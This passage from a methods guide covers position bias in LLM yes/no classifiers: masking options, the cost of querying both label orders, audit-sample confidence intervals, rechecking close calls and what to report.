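The method takes two queries per text, as swapping does, and the model has to generate at least a sentence in response to the first. It makes more sense as a check on a few hundred texts than as a way to label the whole dataset.

### Hiding the options from each other

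Someone who runs an open model can remove all information about the order of the options by preventing them from attending to each other and starting them all at the same position number. Each option can still attend to the text and the question.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried this in AnyJev with Qwen2.5 7B and a question with 18 options. Accuracy fell to 0.042, below the 0.056 expected from guessing, compared with 0.633 when they averaged over rotations of the list. When they hid the options from each other but left the position numbers unchanged, accuracy was still 0.092. They concluded that the model needs to see the other options to choose among them.

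That can't be true of every model. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) used the same idea on Llama 2 models without retraining them, and their accuracy on exam questions was within or above the middle half of the scores from 24 ordinary runs. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested the method, which they call tree attention, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to choose from lists. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 67.9% to 66.8% when they added tree attention after training, but was still 67.9% when they trained the model with it from the start. The order of the options had no effect in either version.

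One difference is that AnyJev reads the probability of a letter, whereas the model from Liu, Go and colleagues scores its internal representation of each option. This may explain why one failed and the other didn't, but neither paper tested it.

*RoToR* (2025) points out that hiding options from each other is a drawback when they need to be compared. PINE avoids this by letting the options attend to each other in both directions. "Yes" and "No" contain little to compare, so the loss might be small for a yes/no classifier, but none of these experiments tested hiding with two printed words.

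A simpler option for a user who reads token probabilities is to leave out the line "Answer Yes or No" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question alone. The prompt then has no label order. Bhatt and Ivanova used prompts like this, and their models still favored one word over the other. Without the instruction, the model may also give more probability to other openings, such as "This", so the user should check how much is left for the two labels.

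### What a second query costs

Asking in both orders doubles the number of queries, but the amount of computation can rise by less. If the text and question come first, the two prompts are identical up to the last line, and a server that caches prompts can process the shared part once and reuse it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that this avoids most of the extra computation from their repeated queries.

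Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens, only the last five change when the labels are swapped, and a service charges a tenth of the usual price for cached tokens. The second query then costs as much as 34.5 ordinary tokens, which adds 11.5% to the input bill instead of 100%. If the labels came before the text, almost nothing could be reused. The saving also depends on whether the service caches prompts this short.

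The two queries can also run at the same time. On exam questions with up to ten options, Liu, Go and colleagues found that using two orders cut the number of questions their model could answer per second from 41.8 to 23.7, but raised the median wait only from 35.5 to 46.9 milliseconds.

Querying a cheap model twice can be better value than querying an expensive model once. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* compared the two approaches on finding the best items in a collection. GPT-4o-mini, with a correction for position bias and a better method for choosing comparisons, found 89% of the best items for about 1.4 cents, while GPT-5.1 found 93% for 28 cents. In the paper's simulation, choosing the comparisons well contributed more than the correction did.

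A user who can afford more than two queries can also vary the wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 20 wordings of the same six-way classification task, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. A majority vote over ten wordings raised accuracy by about 9% and made the results much steadier, at ten times the cost. But the best and worst wordings listed the six labels in the same order, and a vote over prompts that share one order doesn't cancel position bias. Half of the wordings should therefore use the other order.

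### A budget for 100,000 texts

Take 100,000 messages, a 300-token prompt, a one-token answer, and the GPT-4o-mini prices above, without caching. One order for every message costs $4.56. Three plans add a check:

| Plan | Queries | Cost | Which labels it can correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both orders for every message | 200,000 | $9.12 | All of them |
| Both orders for a random 1,000 | 101,000 | $4.61 | Only those in the sample, though it can also correct the total |
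| Second order for close calls, if 15% are close | 115,000 | $5.24 | Only the close calls |

At these prices, the cheaper plans save less than five dollars, which is too little to justify a weaker result. With a model that costs a hundred times as much, they would save about $390 to $450, enough to make them worth considering.

**The audit sample.** Suppose 80 of the 1,000 sampled messages flip. The flip rate p is 8%, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

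p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.08 ± 0.017

So between 6.3% and 9.7% of all the messages, or 6,300 to 9,700, would probably flip. If no message in the sample flips, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. A common substitute is an upper limit of 3/n, or 0.3% here.

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. Suppose the model follows the last label in 70 of the 80 flips and the first label in the other ten. If another 160 messages get "yes" in both orders, the share of "yes" is 17% in yes-first order and 23% in no-first order. If the full run used yes-first order and reported 17,000 threats, the average over both orders would be about 20,000, with a 95% interval from 19,100 to 20,900. The audit corrects the total this way, but it doesn't show which unsampled messages have the wrong label. To compare two collections, the user needs a sample from each.

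Some of the 80 flips may be ordinary variation between runs. Sending the original prompt again for the same 1,000 messages would measure this variation and cost another five cents.

The third plan rechecks only close calls. It sends the prompt in the second order only when the first order gives a p(yes) between 0.2 and 0.8 (log-odds between −1.39 and 1.39). This works if position bias is small, but a strong bias can push a close call outside that range, so the plan never checks it.

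Suppose a message would have log-odds of −0.5 for "yes" without position bias, and being listed first adds 2.5 to a label's log-odds. In yes-first order the log-odds are 2.0, so p(yes) is 0.88 and the plan accepts the "yes". The other order would have given log-odds of −3.0, or a p(yes) of 0.05. The average of the two log-odds is −0.5, so the balanced label is "no".

If position adds b to the log-odds of "Yes" in the first order, averaging the two orders changes the label only when the first answer's log-odds are between zero and b. The range of log-odds that triggers a second query must therefore be at least as wide as the bias, but it needs to cover only one side of zero. If the model favors the last label and the full run prints "Yes" first, b is negative, and only "no" answers can change.

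This range can be set from an audit sample, where half the difference between each message's two log-odds gives its b. If b is between −1 and 0 for 99% of the sample, checking every "no" with log-odds above −1 should miss few labels that averaging would change. This is safer than picking 0.2 and 0.8 in advance, but it can still miss rare messages with an unusually large bias.

A model's confidence in its first answer can depend on the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original research proposal and a version with a planted flaw. Even when a model chose correctly in both orders, showing the original second made it reason for longer, which lowered its confidence.

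Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a similar plan for long lists and stop once the leading option is far enough ahead. They measure the lead in log-odds, because differences in probability become too small to be useful near 1. They always use at least two orders, which with only two labels means asking every question both ways.

### What to report

Liu, Go and colleagues recommend reporting performance over several orders, and a yes/no classifier has only two. For the threat example, a complete report could contain these entries:

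| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | The full text in both orders, with the model version, dates and reasoning setting |
| Flip rate | 8.0% of 1,000 random messages (95% interval 6.3% to 9.7%), and 1.2% when the same prompt ran twice |
| Direction | 70 of the 80 flips followed the last label; "yes" share 17% in yes-first order and 23% in no-first order |
| Accuracy, yes-first | 78 of 100 known threats and 192 of 200 known harmless messages |
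| Accuracy, no-first | 87 of 100 known threats and 184 of 200 known harmless messages |
| Rule for disagreements | Average the log-odds, and send messages with an average between −0.3 and 0.3 to a reviewer |

Accuracy on the 300 known messages is almost the same in both orders (90.0% and 90.3%), but the model finds more threats and raises more false alarms when the prompt lists "no" first.

Researchers should state how they handle disagreements between the two orders, because discarding them can remove a large part of the data. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging which of two pieces of code people would prefer, discards any judgment on a single criterion that changes when the two pieces are swapped. This almost eliminated a 12.9-point bias toward the first piece. The paper puts the share of judgments removed at about 34%, although its totals before and after imply 26%. If a classifier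 discards texts in the same way, researchers should report how many it discards and whether the accuracy figures include them.
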